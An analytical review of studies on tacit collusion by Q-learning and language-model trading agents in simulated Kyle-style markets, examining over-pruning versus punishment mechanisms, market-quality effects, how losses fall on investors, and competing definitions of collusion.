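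### Programs that choose their own forgetting rate

The prisoner's dilemma suggests that restraint through over-pruning would disappear if traders could improve their programs. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding a second layer of Q-learning, in which each program chose α from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The program kept its choice for 10 million periods, then used its average profit over that time to update its estimate of how well the choice worked. Its state in this second layer was its average profit from the previous 10 million periods.

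In the low-noise market, both programs settled on 0.01, the most profitable shared rate, in 957 of 1,000 sessions. In the high-noise market, both chose 0.01 in 710 sessions and 0.1 in 272. They never both settled on 0.001, although either program would have gained at first by switching to it while the other did not.

When one program's α was fixed at 0.001, the other always learned to use 0.001 too. A program that learns better by lowering its α therefore gains only until its rival does the same. This matching resembles the price-trigger mechanism more than over-pruning. An average over 10 million periods contains almost no noise, so unlucky noise orders are unlikely to explain the choice of α. But each program can respond to the fall in its own profit when its rival adopts a lower α.

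In the March 2025 version, Dou and colleagues generalize from this kind of result, arguing that traders are unlikely to seek an advantage through better algorithms because their rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. The experiment supports this only for two programs that choose from three settings and can wait millions of periods for the rival to respond.

### Other checks on the simulations

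Dou and colleagues also found similar results with a market maker that fully understood the market. Like their test with a Q-learning market maker, this is a weak test when ξ is 500, because the market maker's beliefs about the speculators hardly affect the price.

They also report that their findings hold with more possible asset values, price levels, and orders, or with a wider range of orders, as long as they adjust α and β so that the programs still learn well. This condition weakens the check because they treat higher profits in the low-noise market as a sign of effective learning.

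### Whether low ξ prevents price triggers

For the third case, Dou and colleagues forced one program to deviate in two markets with ξ = 5, one with σu = 0.1 and the other with σu = 100. In both, the deviating program returned to its usual order at once and its rival didn't react. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the market maker's focus on working out the asset's value.

Under the pricing rule at ξ = 5, the market maker's estimate of the value accounts for less than 1 per cent of the price impact, so it is very unlikely to be what prevents punishment.

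The market with ξ = 5 and σu = 0.1 is almost a copy of one with ξ = 500 and σu = 10. Prices are the same, while all orders, profits and starting estimates are 100 times smaller. The learning rule only adds and averages these numbers, so every later estimate is also 100 times smaller and the ranking of the orders doesn't change. Given the same random draws, the programs would make almost the same choices throughout training.

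The published profits fit this arithmetic. With ξ = 5 and σu = 2, each program earned about 0.54. The equivalent market with ξ = 500 has σu = 200. Dou and colleagues found profits in that market of about 54 at σu = 100 and 54.5 at σu = 250.

At ξ = 500, σu = 10 (a logarithm of 2.3) lies in the range where over-pruning starts to replace price triggers. The lack of punishment at ξ = 5 and σu = 0.1 may therefore have the same cause as in the high-noise market, which is that noise is too large relative to the orders. The two markets should then behave alike, so this explanation would be wrong if a clear response to deviations appeared at ξ = 500 and σu = 10.

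Dou and colleagues also state that the U-shaped curve is highly robust across different levels of ξ. If it appears at ξ = 5, over-pruning alone can't explain it, because over-pruning weakens as noise falls and would produce a curve that only rises with noise. Something else would have to restrain the programs when noise is low, and price triggers are the obvious candidate.

A run with much less noise would separate the two explanations:

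| Market with ξ = 5 | Equivalent σu at ξ = 500 | If only relative noise matters | If low ξ prevents price triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| σu = 100 | 10,000 | Over-pruning | Over-pruning |
| σu = 2 | 200 | Over-pruning | Over-pruning |
| σu = 0.1 | 10 | A mixture | Over-pruning |
| σu = 0.001 | 0.1 | Price triggers | Over-pruning |

The pricing rule also indicates how low ξ would have to be for the market to behave like Kyle's. Suppose the speculators place cartel orders, which total 1/(2λ) for each unit by which the asset's value differs from its average, and noise shrinks towards zero. The market maker can then read the value almost exactly from the order flow, and its estimate rises by γ = 2λ for each unit. Putting this into the formula for the price impact gives

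λ = ξ/(ξ² − θ).

If ξ² is greater than θ, the price impact settles at this level. The orders stay the same size as noise disappears, so deviations become easy to detect. If ξ² is less than θ, the formula has no positive solution, and the orders shrink with the noise, as in Kyle's market. With θ = 0.1, the boundary is at ξ ≈ 0.32, far below 5.

A proper test of the third case would therefore use a ξ such as 0.1, which gives the market maker's estimate a weight of 91 per cent. If price triggers appeared at ξ = 5 and σu = 0.001 but not at ξ = 0.1 with any noise level, the theory's impossibility result would still hold, but the market with ξ = 5 would belong with the high-ξ cases.

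## What happens to price information, liquidity and other traders' losses

Both mechanisms bring the speculators' total order closer to a cartel's. How this affects other traders depends on how the market maker sets the price. In Kyle's market, the market maker responds to lighter informed trading by raising the price impact, so noise traders lose more. In the simulated markets with ξ = 500, the price impact hardly changes, and the added losses fall on the information-insensitive investors.

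### Three measures of market quality

Dou and colleagues judge a market by its price informativeness, mispricing and liquidity. All three depend on the speculators' total trading intensity B, which is their combined order X divided by v − v̄.

Price informativeness compares the size of informed orders with the size of noise orders:

informativeness = var(X)/var(u) = B²σv²/σu².

A higher ratio makes it easier to work out the asset's value from the order flow. For someone who knows B and sees the order flow or the price, the share of the original uncertainty about the value that remains is

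1/(1 + informativeness).

Half the uncertainty remains if informed and noise orders have the same variance, and a tenth remains if informed orders have nine times the variance of noise orders.

Mispricing is the gap between an asset's value and its average price at that value:

mispricing = |E[p | v] − v| = (1 − λB)|v − v̄|.

Averaging the price over the noise orders leaves only the part of the gap that comes from the speculators' restraint and the market maker's pricing.

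The third measure, liquidity, is less conventional. It depends on how much of an extra noise order ends up in the market maker's inventory m:

liquidity = 1/(∂|m|/∂u) = 1/|1 − ξλ|.

The second form follows because the information-insensitive investors absorb ξλ units of each unit of order flow. If the market maker holds half of each extra unit, liquidity is 2. Kyle's market has no such investors, so the market maker holds everything and this measure always equals 1. The price impact λ is a better guide to liquidity there, since it determines how much more a trader pays for a larger order.

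In the July 2024 version of the study, Dou and colleagues measured mispricing against the value the market maker expects after seeing the order flow. That measure is always zero in Kyle's market, even when the speculators form a cartel, because the price always equals this expectation. The current measure also includes private information that has not reached the price. The earlier version also took the logarithm of informativeness, so its figures are not comparable with the later ones.

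### Noise traders pay in Kyle's market

Suppose the asset's value and the noise orders both have a standard deviation of 1. Kyle's market maker sets the price equal to the expected value given the order flow, which requires a price impact of

λ = B/(B² + 1).

When the asset is worth one unit more than average, its price therefore rises by λB = B²/(B² + 1), where B is the speculators' total trading intensity. The formulas for the speculators' orders give a rise of I/(I + 1) if the I speculators compete and 1/2 if they form a cartel. Equating the two expressions gives B² = I under competition, so B = √I, and B = 1 for a cartel of any size.

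When two competing speculators form a cartel, their total trading intensity falls from 1.41 to 1 and price informativeness falls from 2 to 1. The share of uncertainty about the asset's value that remains after trading rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Mispricing also rises, from 1/3 to 1/2 of the difference between the asset's value and its average value.

The price impact rises from 0.471 to 0.5, although the speculators trade less. Their lighter trading makes each unit of order flow more likely to be noise, which lowers the price impact, but it also means that an informed order of a given size reflects a larger difference in value, which raises the price impact. The second effect is stronger when B is above 1.

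The rise in price impact is what hurts the noise traders. A noise order of u units moves the price against itself by λu on each of those units, which costs λu². The speculators' orders also move the price, but in a direction unrelated to the noise order, so they make no difference on average. The noise traders' average loss is therefore

λσu².

The noise traders' total loss rises from 0.471 to 0.5, or by 6 per cent. The market maker breaks even, so the speculators gain everything the noise traders lose. A cartel that maximises its own profit in this market therefore also maximises the noise traders' losses.

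With more speculators, competition would have protected the noise traders better, so a cartel costs them more:

| Speculators | Total intensity under competition | Uncertainty left under competition | Price impact under competition | Rise in noise traders' losses under a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.500 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 33% | 0.471 | 6% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 25% | 0.433 | 15% |
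| 5 | 2.24 | 17% | 0.373 | 34% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 9% | 0.287 | 74% |

Under a cartel, the uncertainty left is always 50 per cent and the price impact is always 0.5.

Tran and Yu's forward-looking Q-learning traders had a total intensity of about 1.11 in a market of this kind. If they had traded steadily at that level, about 45 per cent of the uncertainty would have remained and noise traders would have lost 5.5 per cent more than under competition. The traders' low profit index suggests that their orders were less steady, so the extra loss was probably smaller. These calculations also assume that the market maker adjusts its pricing rule. If the rule is fixed, the market maker bears the loss instead.

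### Prices and liquidity when the price impact is fixed

The figures below are for ξ = 500, two speculators and an asset value with a standard deviation of 1. In the middle column, total trading intensity is halfway between the two benchmarks, so the profit index is 0.75 if orders are steady.

| | Competition | Halfway | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total order for an asset worth one unit more than average | 333 | 292 | 250 |
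| Average price rise | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Mispricing | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Informativeness, σu = 100 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Uncertainty left, σu = 100 | 8% | 11% | 14% |
| Informativeness, σu = 250 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Uncertainty left, σu = 250 | 36% | 42% | 50% |

Moving from competition to a cartel lowers informativeness by 44 per cent at any noise level, because the total order falls by a quarter and informativeness depends on its square. How much information this removes depends on the noise. With σu = 0.1, informativeness falls from 11.1 million to 6.3 million, but less than a millionth of the uncertainty about the asset's value remains in either case, so anyone who knows how heavily the speculators trade can still calculate that value almost exactly from the price.

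The price is still wrong by a third to a half of the difference between the asset's value and its average. People who trade at that price without correcting it lose from the error, and people who try to correct it without knowing that the speculators are holding back may lose too. Suppose the price is 0.50 above average because the speculators are trading as a cartel. An observer who believes they are competing will conclude that the asset is worth 0.75 more than average, when it is worth 1 more.

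Goldstein lists lower liquidity among the harms of this kind of trading. In the market with ξ = 500, this is true by the study's measure but makes almost no practical difference. From the pricing rule, the market maker's share of an extra unit of order flow is

1 − ξλ = θ(1 − ξγ)/(ξ² + θ),

where θ is the weight on pricing errors and γ is how much the market maker's estimate of the asset's value rises per unit of order flow. When noise is very low, γ is about 1/B. The market maker's inventory then changes by about 0.2 millionths of a unit under competition and 0.4 millionths under a cartel. The liquidity measure falls by half, from about 5 million to 2.5 million. But a noise trader who buys 100 units still raises the price by 0.20, as before.

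Restraint by informed traders affects liquidity more in Kyle's market, where it raises the cost of every noise order, but the study's own measure would not show this.

### How the losses are divided

If the price impact is 1/ξ, the formula for the noise traders' average loss becomes

σu²/ξ.

This is 20 when σu = 100 and 125 when σu = 250, whatever the speculators do. Their extra profit from restraint must therefore come from the information-insensitive investors, who take the other side of nearly all the order flow.

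Dou and colleagues report the average gains and losses in three markets with ξ = 500. The last column below adds what the investors would have gained or lost if the speculators had competed and earned 48.9 each:

| σu | Each speculator | Noise traders | Information-insensitive investors | The same investors under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +54 | about 0 | −108 | −98 |
| 100 | +54 | −20 | −88 | −78 |
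| 250 | +54.5 | −125 | +16 | +27 |

The market maker roughly breaks even in all three markets. The speculators' restraint costs the investors about 10 or 11 per period at every noise level.

Dou and colleagues explain that when σu = 100, the speculators' profits come from both noise traders and information-insensitive investors. That is true of total profits, but the noise traders would also have lost 20 if the speculators had competed, so the speculators' restraint doesn't increase the noise traders' losses.

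The investors lose more when the speculators form a cartel than when they compete. For example, if an asset is worth 1 more than average and the speculators compete, the investors sell 333 units at 0.33 below their value and lose 111. If the speculators form a cartel, the investors sell only 250 units, but at 0.50 below their value, and lose 125. The loss per unit rises by half, which outweighs the drop in units sold. When the asset is worth less than average, the investors lose by buying it for more than it is worth.

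Larger pricing errors don't always mean larger losses for these investors. If the speculators bought 125 units in total, the price would rise by 0.25 and mispricing would be 0.75. The investors would sell 125 units and lose 94, less than they lose to a cartel. The investors lose the most when the price moves halfway to the asset's value, which is the outcome a cartel chooses.

The same investors also earn money from noise traders. They sell when noise orders push the price up and buy when noise orders push it down, earning σu²/ξ on average, which is the amount the noise traders lose. This income exceeds the investors' losses to the speculators once σu is above about 230, which explains their gain of 16 when σu = 250.

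Dou and colleagues see a parallel in a study by Chen, Peng and Zhou (2024). It found that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from retail investors who trade on patterns in past prices (technical analysis), and that these investors can make money when markets are noisy. The similarity supports the model's choice of investors, but it isn't evidence of restraint, because the model produces the same pattern when the speculators compete.

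The reported figures for the market with ξ = 5 and σu = 2 are inconsistent. Each of the two speculators earns about 0.54, and the July 2025 version, which is the latest, gives the noise traders' loss as 1.08, equal to the speculators' combined profit. The information-insensitive investors would then lose nothing, and Dou and colleagues describe these investors' role as negligible. But the price impact in this market is about 0.2, so under the pricing rule the noise traders should lose about 0.2 × 2², or 0.8. An earlier 2025 version gave that figure for their loss.

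If the noise traders lose 0.8, the investors must lose the other 0.28, about a quarter of the speculators' profit. Competing speculators would have earned 0.98 in total, with 0.18 of that coming from the investors. The extra 0.10 that speculators earn through restraint therefore comes entirely from the investors, even in a market where their role is supposed to be negligible.

All these amounts are transfers from some traders to others. The model has no companies that raise money at the market price and no savers who choose what to fund, so it doesn't measure the wider costs of inaccurate prices. It also leaves out the value of protection to a hedger, which may exceed the average trading loss.

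### More speculators and more patience

Dou and colleagues also report how the efficiency measures change with the number of speculators and their patience. They divide informativeness and liquidity in the simulations by their values under a cartel of the same size. A ratio of 1 means prices are only as informative, or the market only as liquid, as under a cartel, and a higher ratio means more informativeness or liquidity.

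As the number of speculators rises from two to nine, both ratios rise and mispricing falls, both at σu = 0.1 and at σu = 100. The theory predicts this for both mechanisms. A cartel's total order is the same however many speculators belong to it, so the higher ratios reflect a real improvement in prices.

They don't show that larger groups hold back less, however. The table gives the figures for competition and for speculators who always trade halfway between the two benchmarks, with ξ = 500:

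| Speculators | Informativeness relative to a cartel, competition | The same, halfway | Mispricing, competition | Mispricing, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.36 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.78 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 3.24 | 1.96 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

In the halfway columns, prices become more informative as the number of speculators grows, even though the intensity index stays at one half. Informativeness under competition grows faster, so the share lost to the speculators' restraint also rises. Compared with competition, two speculators who trade halfway reduce informativeness by 23 per cent, and nine reduce it by 40 per cent.

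The effect of patience differs between the two mechanisms. When Dou and colleagues made traders more patient by raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95, the informativeness and liquidity ratios fell and mispricing rose in the low-noise market. In the high-noise market, the change had little effect on any of these measures.

These results closely follow the profit index because, with a fixed price impact and steady orders, the speculators' total trading intensity determines their profits, price informativeness and mispricing at any given noise level. The efficiency measures show how the speculators' restraint affects prices, but they add little independent evidence of it.

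The ratios can also be misleading when noise changes. In theory, more noise weakens price triggers and so raises informativeness relative to a cartel's. Dou and colleagues describe this as greater market efficiency. With two speculators, the ratio can rise from 1 to at most 1.78. But if σu rises from 0.1 to 1, informativeness under a cartel falls to a hundredth of its previous level. Prices therefore become less informative than before, even though they are closer to what competition would achieve at that noise level.

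### When information costs money

The speculators in all these markets receive their information for free. If they had to pay for it, the extra profit from trading with restraint could attract more informed traders, who would bring the price closer to the asset's value.

Pastushkov (2024), in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, simulated a market in which 100 traders learn by trial and error whether to buy information about an asset's next payoff. They also learn what share of their wealth to invest in the asset, so they can trade cautiously. Prices with these strategic traders were less efficient than in a comparable market of purely competitive traders when information was cheap, but could be more efficient when it was expensive.

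The market with ξ = 500 shows how this could happen. Suppose the asset is always worth one unit more than average and information costs each trader 60 per period. Two competing speculators would each earn 55.6 before this cost, so only one trader buys the information and the price rises by 0.50. If two speculators instead trade halfway between the benchmarks, each earns 60.8, so both can afford the information and the price rises by 0.58.

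At a cost of 15, restraint makes prices less informative. When speculators compete, four can cover the cost, and together they raise the price by 0.80. With restraint at the halfway level, seven can cover the cost, but together they raise the price by only 0.69.

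## Whether anyone enforces the restraint, and whether it is collusion

In the market with ξ = 500, the information-insensitive investors lose as much to speculators who undervalue large orders as to speculators who would be punished for placing them, if both groups trade equally lightly. Economists and commentators disagree about whether both groups are colluding. They disagree partly about what "collusion" means and partly about the facts, because profits don't show how the other traders would respond if one of them began trading more heavily.

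### Agreement, punishment or profit

Brown's objection appeared in August 2025, the month after the current version of the main study. Brown counts 322 uses of "collusion" and related words in the study's 44 pages, although its abstract says that the programs have no agreement, communication or intent. Brown argues that a secret agreement requires an agreement and that wrongdoing requires intent. According to the column's headline, the programs' behavior is just how markets work.

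The headline is partly right, since any trader whose orders move the price holds back to some degree. But the competitive benchmark already includes that restraint, and the profit index measures only restraint beyond it. The point is therefore a stronger objection to the word "collusion" than to the finding.

Dou and colleagues deliberately define collusion by traders' behaviour rather than their intent, which legal definitions usually emphasise. Their definition requires only that the traders earn extra joint profit and that a trader would be tempted to deviate in a way that harms the others. Tran and Yu also require a response that makes the deviation unprofitable.

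The three definitions give different answers for two speculators who each buy 125 units instead of 167:

| Why each buys only 125 | Collusion for Brown? | For Tran and Yu? | For Dou and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They secretly agreed to, but neither would punish a deviation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each would punish a deviation heavily enough to make it unprofitable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each undervalues larger orders | No | No | Yes |

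Dou and colleagues concede that the last case, over-pruning, may not count as collusion as Calvano and colleagues used the term in studying learning programs that set prices. But they argue that over-pruning is just as robust as price triggers and has largely the same effects on profits, liquidity and prices. They were responding to economists who call conduct collusion only if deviations are punished, not to Brown, whose column appeared later.

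A definition of collusion that requires punishment need not require intent. Tran and Yu count any response that makes deviating unprofitable as punishment, whatever rule produces it, so a program that simply copied its rival's last move could qualify.

Economists also used the word "collusion" for programs that had no agreement well before the main study. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that collusion by programs that choose their own pricing rules doesn't violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition, and proposes a way to make it unlawful.

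Goldstein made a similar point in an interview with Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*. The researchers know everything in the programs' code, and none of it concerns collusion. Goldstein concludes that regulators shouldn't think of collusion between algorithms as arising from communication.

However, a definition of collusion could be too broad. *Clarification of ‘Algorithmic Collusion without Threats’* (2026), a paper on pricing, argues that any reasonable definition must leave some strategy that isn't collusive. When demand is static, an algorithm that learns its best reply looks exactly like a good algorithm. An outcome therefore can't be collusion if all but one of the players are making their best replies.

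Suppose one speculator always buys 125 and the other makes its best reply, 187.5. Together they earn 117, more than the 111 that two competitors would earn. One can argue that they aren't colluding, because the second speculator is only profiting from a rival that buys too little. That argument doesn't apply if both undervalue large orders, since neither is then making its best reply, so the result could still count as collusion.

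The distinction matters even to someone who cares only about the harm because, as Tran and Yu point out, an enforced cartel calls for a different remedy from one that results from traders misreading their market. In the main study, hiding the last price from the programs removed their restraint when noise was low. Hiding it would probably do little when noise is high, because the programs hardly use that price then.

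### Comparing a market with its copy

Tran and Yu test whether anyone enforces the restraint by copying a running market, including its traders, their memories and all future random draws. They force one trader in the copy to deviate for one period, then let both markets continue and compare them.

For example, suppose two speculators each buy 125 units of an asset worth 1 more than average. Each unit bought raises the price by 1/500, and noise traders buy 43 units. In the original market, the price rises by 0.586 and each speculator earns 51.8. In the copy, the researchers make the first speculator buy 187.5 units. With the other orders unchanged, the price rises by 0.711 and the first speculator earns 54.2.

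Suppose the next asset has the same value. If the second speculator buys 125 in both markets, it hasn't responded to the deviation. If it buys 125 in the original market and 167 in the copy, the deviation must have caused the difference, because nothing else differs between the markets.

The immediate gain in this example is only 2.4, compared with an average of 7.8, because the noise traders' purchases raise the price, which costs more on a larger order. Sharing the noise therefore isolates the rival's response, but the gain from a single deviation still depends on the noise drawn. Dou and colleagues handled randomness in their own tests by averaging 10,000 simulated paths in each of 1,000 sessions. That would be expensive with language models, which need a separate call for every order.

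Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Tran and Yu therefore gave both markets the same random seeds, the numbers that determine which answer a model picks. They checked the pairing by copying markets without forcing a deviation. Models they ran on their own servers placed identical orders in 94 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with only 23 to 45 per cent for models they reached through OpenAI's service. The mismatches made the OpenAI results less precise but did not bias them.

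The forced deviation is either the trader's best reply or a larger shift in its order, equal to two standard deviations of noise. Tran and Yu conclude that a rival punishes the deviation if it responds significantly more aggressively than a trader that doesn't punish would, and if the deviation isn't significantly profitable.

Another test uses placebos, which are traders that can't be colluding, such as a trader with no rival or one that considers only the current period's profit. If a placebo trades the same way as a pair of forward-looking rivals, strategy isn't needed to explain the pair's restraint.

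Another check is to change the amount of noise trading. In Kyle's market, the intensity index of every equilibrium stays the same when noise trading increases. If a pair's index changes with the noise, the traders are probably following a fixed rule.

### Traders that are known to punish

The test must also be able to find punishment where it exists. It did so for the Q-learning programs in the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues. After one firm cut its price, its rival cut its own price by 1.3 times as much in the next period, and the firm that cut first lost money.

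Even here, "punishment" may be too specific. When Tran and Yu forced one of these firms to raise its price, the rival also cut its price. The programs seem to react to any departure from the usual prices, including one that helps the rival.

Tran and Yu instructed language-model traders to punish each other for breaking an agreement. They told two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, that the two had agreed to order 0.35 times the asset's value. If either saw the other order over 0.2 more than that in the last two periods, it was to order the full value. When one copy was forced to deviate, the other raised its trading intensity by 0.34, and the deviation was no longer clearly profitable. With GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, the increase was 0.58 and the deviating trader lost money.

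Enforcement failed when the instructed Qwen3-8B traders saw only the total order flow. Noise set off so much needless punishment that their total intensity was 0.97 instead of the agreed 0.70. Their response to a real deviation was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero, and deviating was profitable. A lack of response in such a market therefore shows that enforcement is ineffective, though traders may still be attempting it.

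### Q-learning traders without enforcement

Tran and Yu then tested Q-learning speculators in 600 simulated Kyle markets. Asset values and noise orders both have a standard deviation of 1, so orders are much smaller than in the main study. For an asset worth one unit more than average, two competing speculators each order about 0.71 units. The programs store the previous period's order flow, and the market maker keeps re-estimating the price impact.

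The forward-looking programs had an intensity index of 0.86, yet when one was forced to deviate, it gained 23 per cent of a period's competitive profit and its rival did not respond. The margin of error on the rival's response was 0.003, so even a weak average response would have shown up.

The short-sighted programs, with an index of 1.24, are a control because the threat of later punishment could not restrain them. Neither pair is colluding by Tran and Yu's definition, but the forward-looking pair meets both of Dou and colleagues' conditions for collusion.

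Tran and Yu confirmed that over-pruning was responsible by changing how the programs learn. They used counterfactual updates, in which a program also works out what the orders it didn't place would have earned and corrects its estimates for those orders too. The technique comes from research by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes on pricing programs.

If a speculator has ordered x at a price of p, an order of x′ would have earned

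(v − p − λ(x′ − x))x′.

The term λ(x′ − x) is the extra price movement that the other order would have caused. In the period described earlier, the first program bought 128 units at a price 0.64 above average and earned 46.1. It would have earned 45.8 with an order of 125, 47.4 with one of 154, and 47.1 with one of 167.

With counterfactual updates, later periods correct the estimate for a large order even if the program has stopped placing it, so a run of bad luck can't leave the estimate permanently too low. The intensity index fell from 0.86 to −0.10 with these updates, which means the programs traded slightly more heavily than competitors.

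Dou and colleagues chose not to update all estimates at once because doing so requires knowledge of how the market works and can go wrong if that knowledge is wrong. In their market, a trader could easily calculate the missing quantity, the price impact λ, by dividing the price change by the order flow, which becomes observable after trading. Price impact is harder to estimate in real markets.

It would also be informative to use counterfactual updates in the main study's high-noise market. If the traders still showed restraint, it would have to come from something other than over-pruning, such as the narrow range of orders they can choose from.

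### A weak response when noise is low

Tran and Yu also ran a low-noise market modelled on the main study's, with σu = 0.1. Two competitors earn 55.6 each, which implies a price impact of 0.002, the same as in the main study with ξ = 500. Unlike in Kyle's market, orders here don't shrink as the noise falls.

The market therefore matches the one in the main study closely, but the programs learn under different conditions:

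| | Dou and colleagues | Tran and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Possible asset values | 10 | 5 |
| Forgetting rate α | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Number of possible orders | 15 | 31 |
| Range of orders | From just below the cartel's to just above the competitive order | Up to 1.5 times the largest competitive order, to buy or sell |
| Gap between neighbouring orders, for an asset worth one unit more than average | 3.6 units | About 24 units |
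| Profit index | About 0.75 | 0.28 |

In this market the rival did respond to a forced deviation. Its trading intensity rose by 0.41, with increases in all five training runs, though only three were statistically significant. Short-sighted programs didn't respond, as we would expect if the response depends on future profits.

But the rival's response of 0.41 was only about a quarter of 1 per cent of a competitor's intensity in this market, which is 167. Since neighbouring orders are 24 units apart, the rival can have moved up one step in only about one case in 50 or 60. Its extra trading reduces the deviating program's profit by roughly 0.13 in the next period. The deviation still gained 0.57 overall, or 1 per cent of a competitive profit.

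In the main study, by comparison, the average response to the largest price shock was about 5 per cent of an order, or 7 units. The difference could come from how the programs learn. With a forgetting rate of 0.15, a result loses 90 per cent of its weight after 14 more updates, so each estimate is based on very little experience. Dou and colleagues found that two programs in their low-noise market did best with a rate of 0.01.

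The wide spacing between orders makes moderate restraint difficult too. For an asset worth 0.6 more than average, the competitive order is 100 and the cartel's is 75, so they are only about one step apart. Tran and Yu's result shows that low noise doesn't guarantee effective punishment, but not that the programs in the main study failed to punish. Running the paired test on those programs with their original settings would settle that more directly.

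### Language models that learn a habit

Q-learning programs start with rough estimates and try every order many times. Language models have habits before they start trading, and these habits can produce a different kind of restraint.

Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to trade against copies of itself. In each period, a prompt describes the market in plain words and gives the asset's value and the results of recent periods. The model replies with an order.

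The training method, group relative policy optimisation, runs sessions in groups of eight that share the same asset values and noise orders. It credits each order with the profit from that period plus discounted profits from later periods. Orders that do better than the group's average become more likely. The model can learn to punish a rival only if later profits count, because punishment brings no immediate reward.

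With σu = 2, the trained model ordered the number in its prompt. If the asset was worth 1.46 more than average, it ordered 1.46. The cartel order is 1.06 times that number and the competitive order is 1.41 times, so the two copies traded almost exactly at the cartel benchmark. Their intensity index was 1.18, and they earned about 1.15 times the competitive profit, which is within the margin of error of the 1.125 times that a perfect cartel would earn.

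The pricing rule shows what the same habit would achieve at other noise levels. In these runs, the price impact stays at the level that suits two competing traders, and the average asset value is zero:

| σu | Competitive order, each, for a value of 1 | Cartel order, each | Intensity index if both order 1 | Profit relative to competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | −7.3 | A loss of 7.5 times the competitive profit |
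| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | −1.7 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.6 | 0.81 |

The traders look like a cartel only at σu = 2. When Tran and Yu trained the model separately at σu = 1, it learned the same habit, but its index was −1.62 and it earned only 30 per cent of the competitive profit. At σu = 0.5, where the habit would have been ruinous, the model didn't adopt it and ended close to the competitive benchmark.

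The other checks also point to a habit. At σu = 2, the model placed the same orders when it had no rival, although a lone trader should order twice the asset's value. A version that learned only from immediate profits behaved identically. The rival did not respond at all to a forced deviation, and a best reply would have gained 24 per cent of a competitive profit.

The model's training had stalled, so it didn't discover this gain. By the end, all eight sessions in a group contained the same orders and earned the same profits, so no order did better than average and the method had nothing to reinforce. Qwen3-4B, a larger model, learned the same behavior at σu = 2. Qwen3-1.7B ended up near the competitive benchmark, even when Tran and Yu made punishment easier to learn by showing the model its rival's orders and doubling the length of the sessions.

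This case shows a difficulty with defining collusion by outcomes. Two copies that repeat the number in their prompt follow the same rule in both markets, but by the definition of Dou and colleagues they are colluding when σu = 2 and not when σu = 1.

### Learning to avoid punishment without learning to punish

In another experiment, Tran and Yu trained Qwen3 models against a scripted rival that did punish. The rival could see the model's orders and normally placed the cartel order. If the model exceeded the cartel order by more than 0.3, the rival ordered twice the competitive amount for three periods.

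Models trained on future as well as immediate profits learned to avoid triggering punishment. By the end of training, they triggered it in 0.1 to 1.3 per cent of periods, compared with 4.3 to 10.6 per cent for models trained only on immediate profits.

The researchers then paired a forward-looking model with a copy of itself. The two had an intensity index of 0.95, close to that of a full cartel, but neither responded when the other deviated, and deviating was profitable. Both had learned to hold back because an earlier rival punished them, and they kept holding back after that rival was gone.

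A trader trained against a punisher can therefore keep holding back even when nobody would punish it for trading more aggressively. The trading record of two copies of such a trader might look just like that of an enforced cartel, since neither copy ever tests how the other would respond to more aggressive trading.

### Language models without training

Most firms that use language models don't train them for a particular market. Tran and Yu also gave a range of models a prompt to maximise their total profit, which didn't mention competition, collusion or punishment. The models received data from up to 30 past periods and their own notes from the previous one. They earned about as much as traders who were competing would, or less, so there were no cartel profits to protect.

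Some of them nevertheless had intensity indexes near or above the cartel's, because they barely adjusted to the depth of the market. A market is deeper when more noise trading hides informed orders and the price impact is lower. If σu quadruples, a lone trader should quadruple its order. The table shows what several models did, giving lone orders for an asset worth one unit more than average:

| | Lone order, σu = 0.5 | Lone order, σu = 2 | Index of two traders, σu = 0.5 | Index of two traders, σu = 2 |
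|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory (competition for two traders) | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.47 | 0.54 | −2.03 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.66 | 0.82 | −5.10 | 1.37 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no reasoning | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, reasoning | 0.48 | 1.88 | 1.21 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The first three models, none of which reasons before answering, trade in nearly the same way in the shallow and deep markets. That trading looks far too heavy or about competitive in the shallow market, and more restrained than a cartel's in the deep one. Telling Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B exactly how the market maker sets the price made little difference, so having to work out the price impact isn't their only problem.

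An intensity index can even suggest a cartel when the traders are losing money. At σu = 1, two Mistral-7B traders had an index of 1.07, almost the same as a cartel's, but lost nearly four times what competing traders would have earned. Their average order was close to a cartel's, but their individual orders varied too much.

In a placebo test, Qwen3-8B responded more to its prompt than to its rival. A lone Qwen3-8B trader raised its intensity by 0.30 when told in its prompt that other traders might know the asset's value. Adding a real rival changed its intensity by −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

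GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning adjusts well to market depth, and its index is above the cartel's in both markets. One explanation is that it expects its rival to trade as if alone, in which case the best reply is the cartel order. Adding a third trader can test this, because the best order against two rivals who each trade as if alone is zero, since their orders already bring the price up to the asset's value.

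GPT-5.4-nano didn't stop trading, however. At σu = 2, it ordered 1.88 times the asset's value when alone, 0.92 times with one rival and 0.91 times with two. It appears to halve its order whenever it has rivals, regardless of how many. When there were two traders, they earned about the competitive profit and didn't punish deviations, although their orders look like a cartel's.

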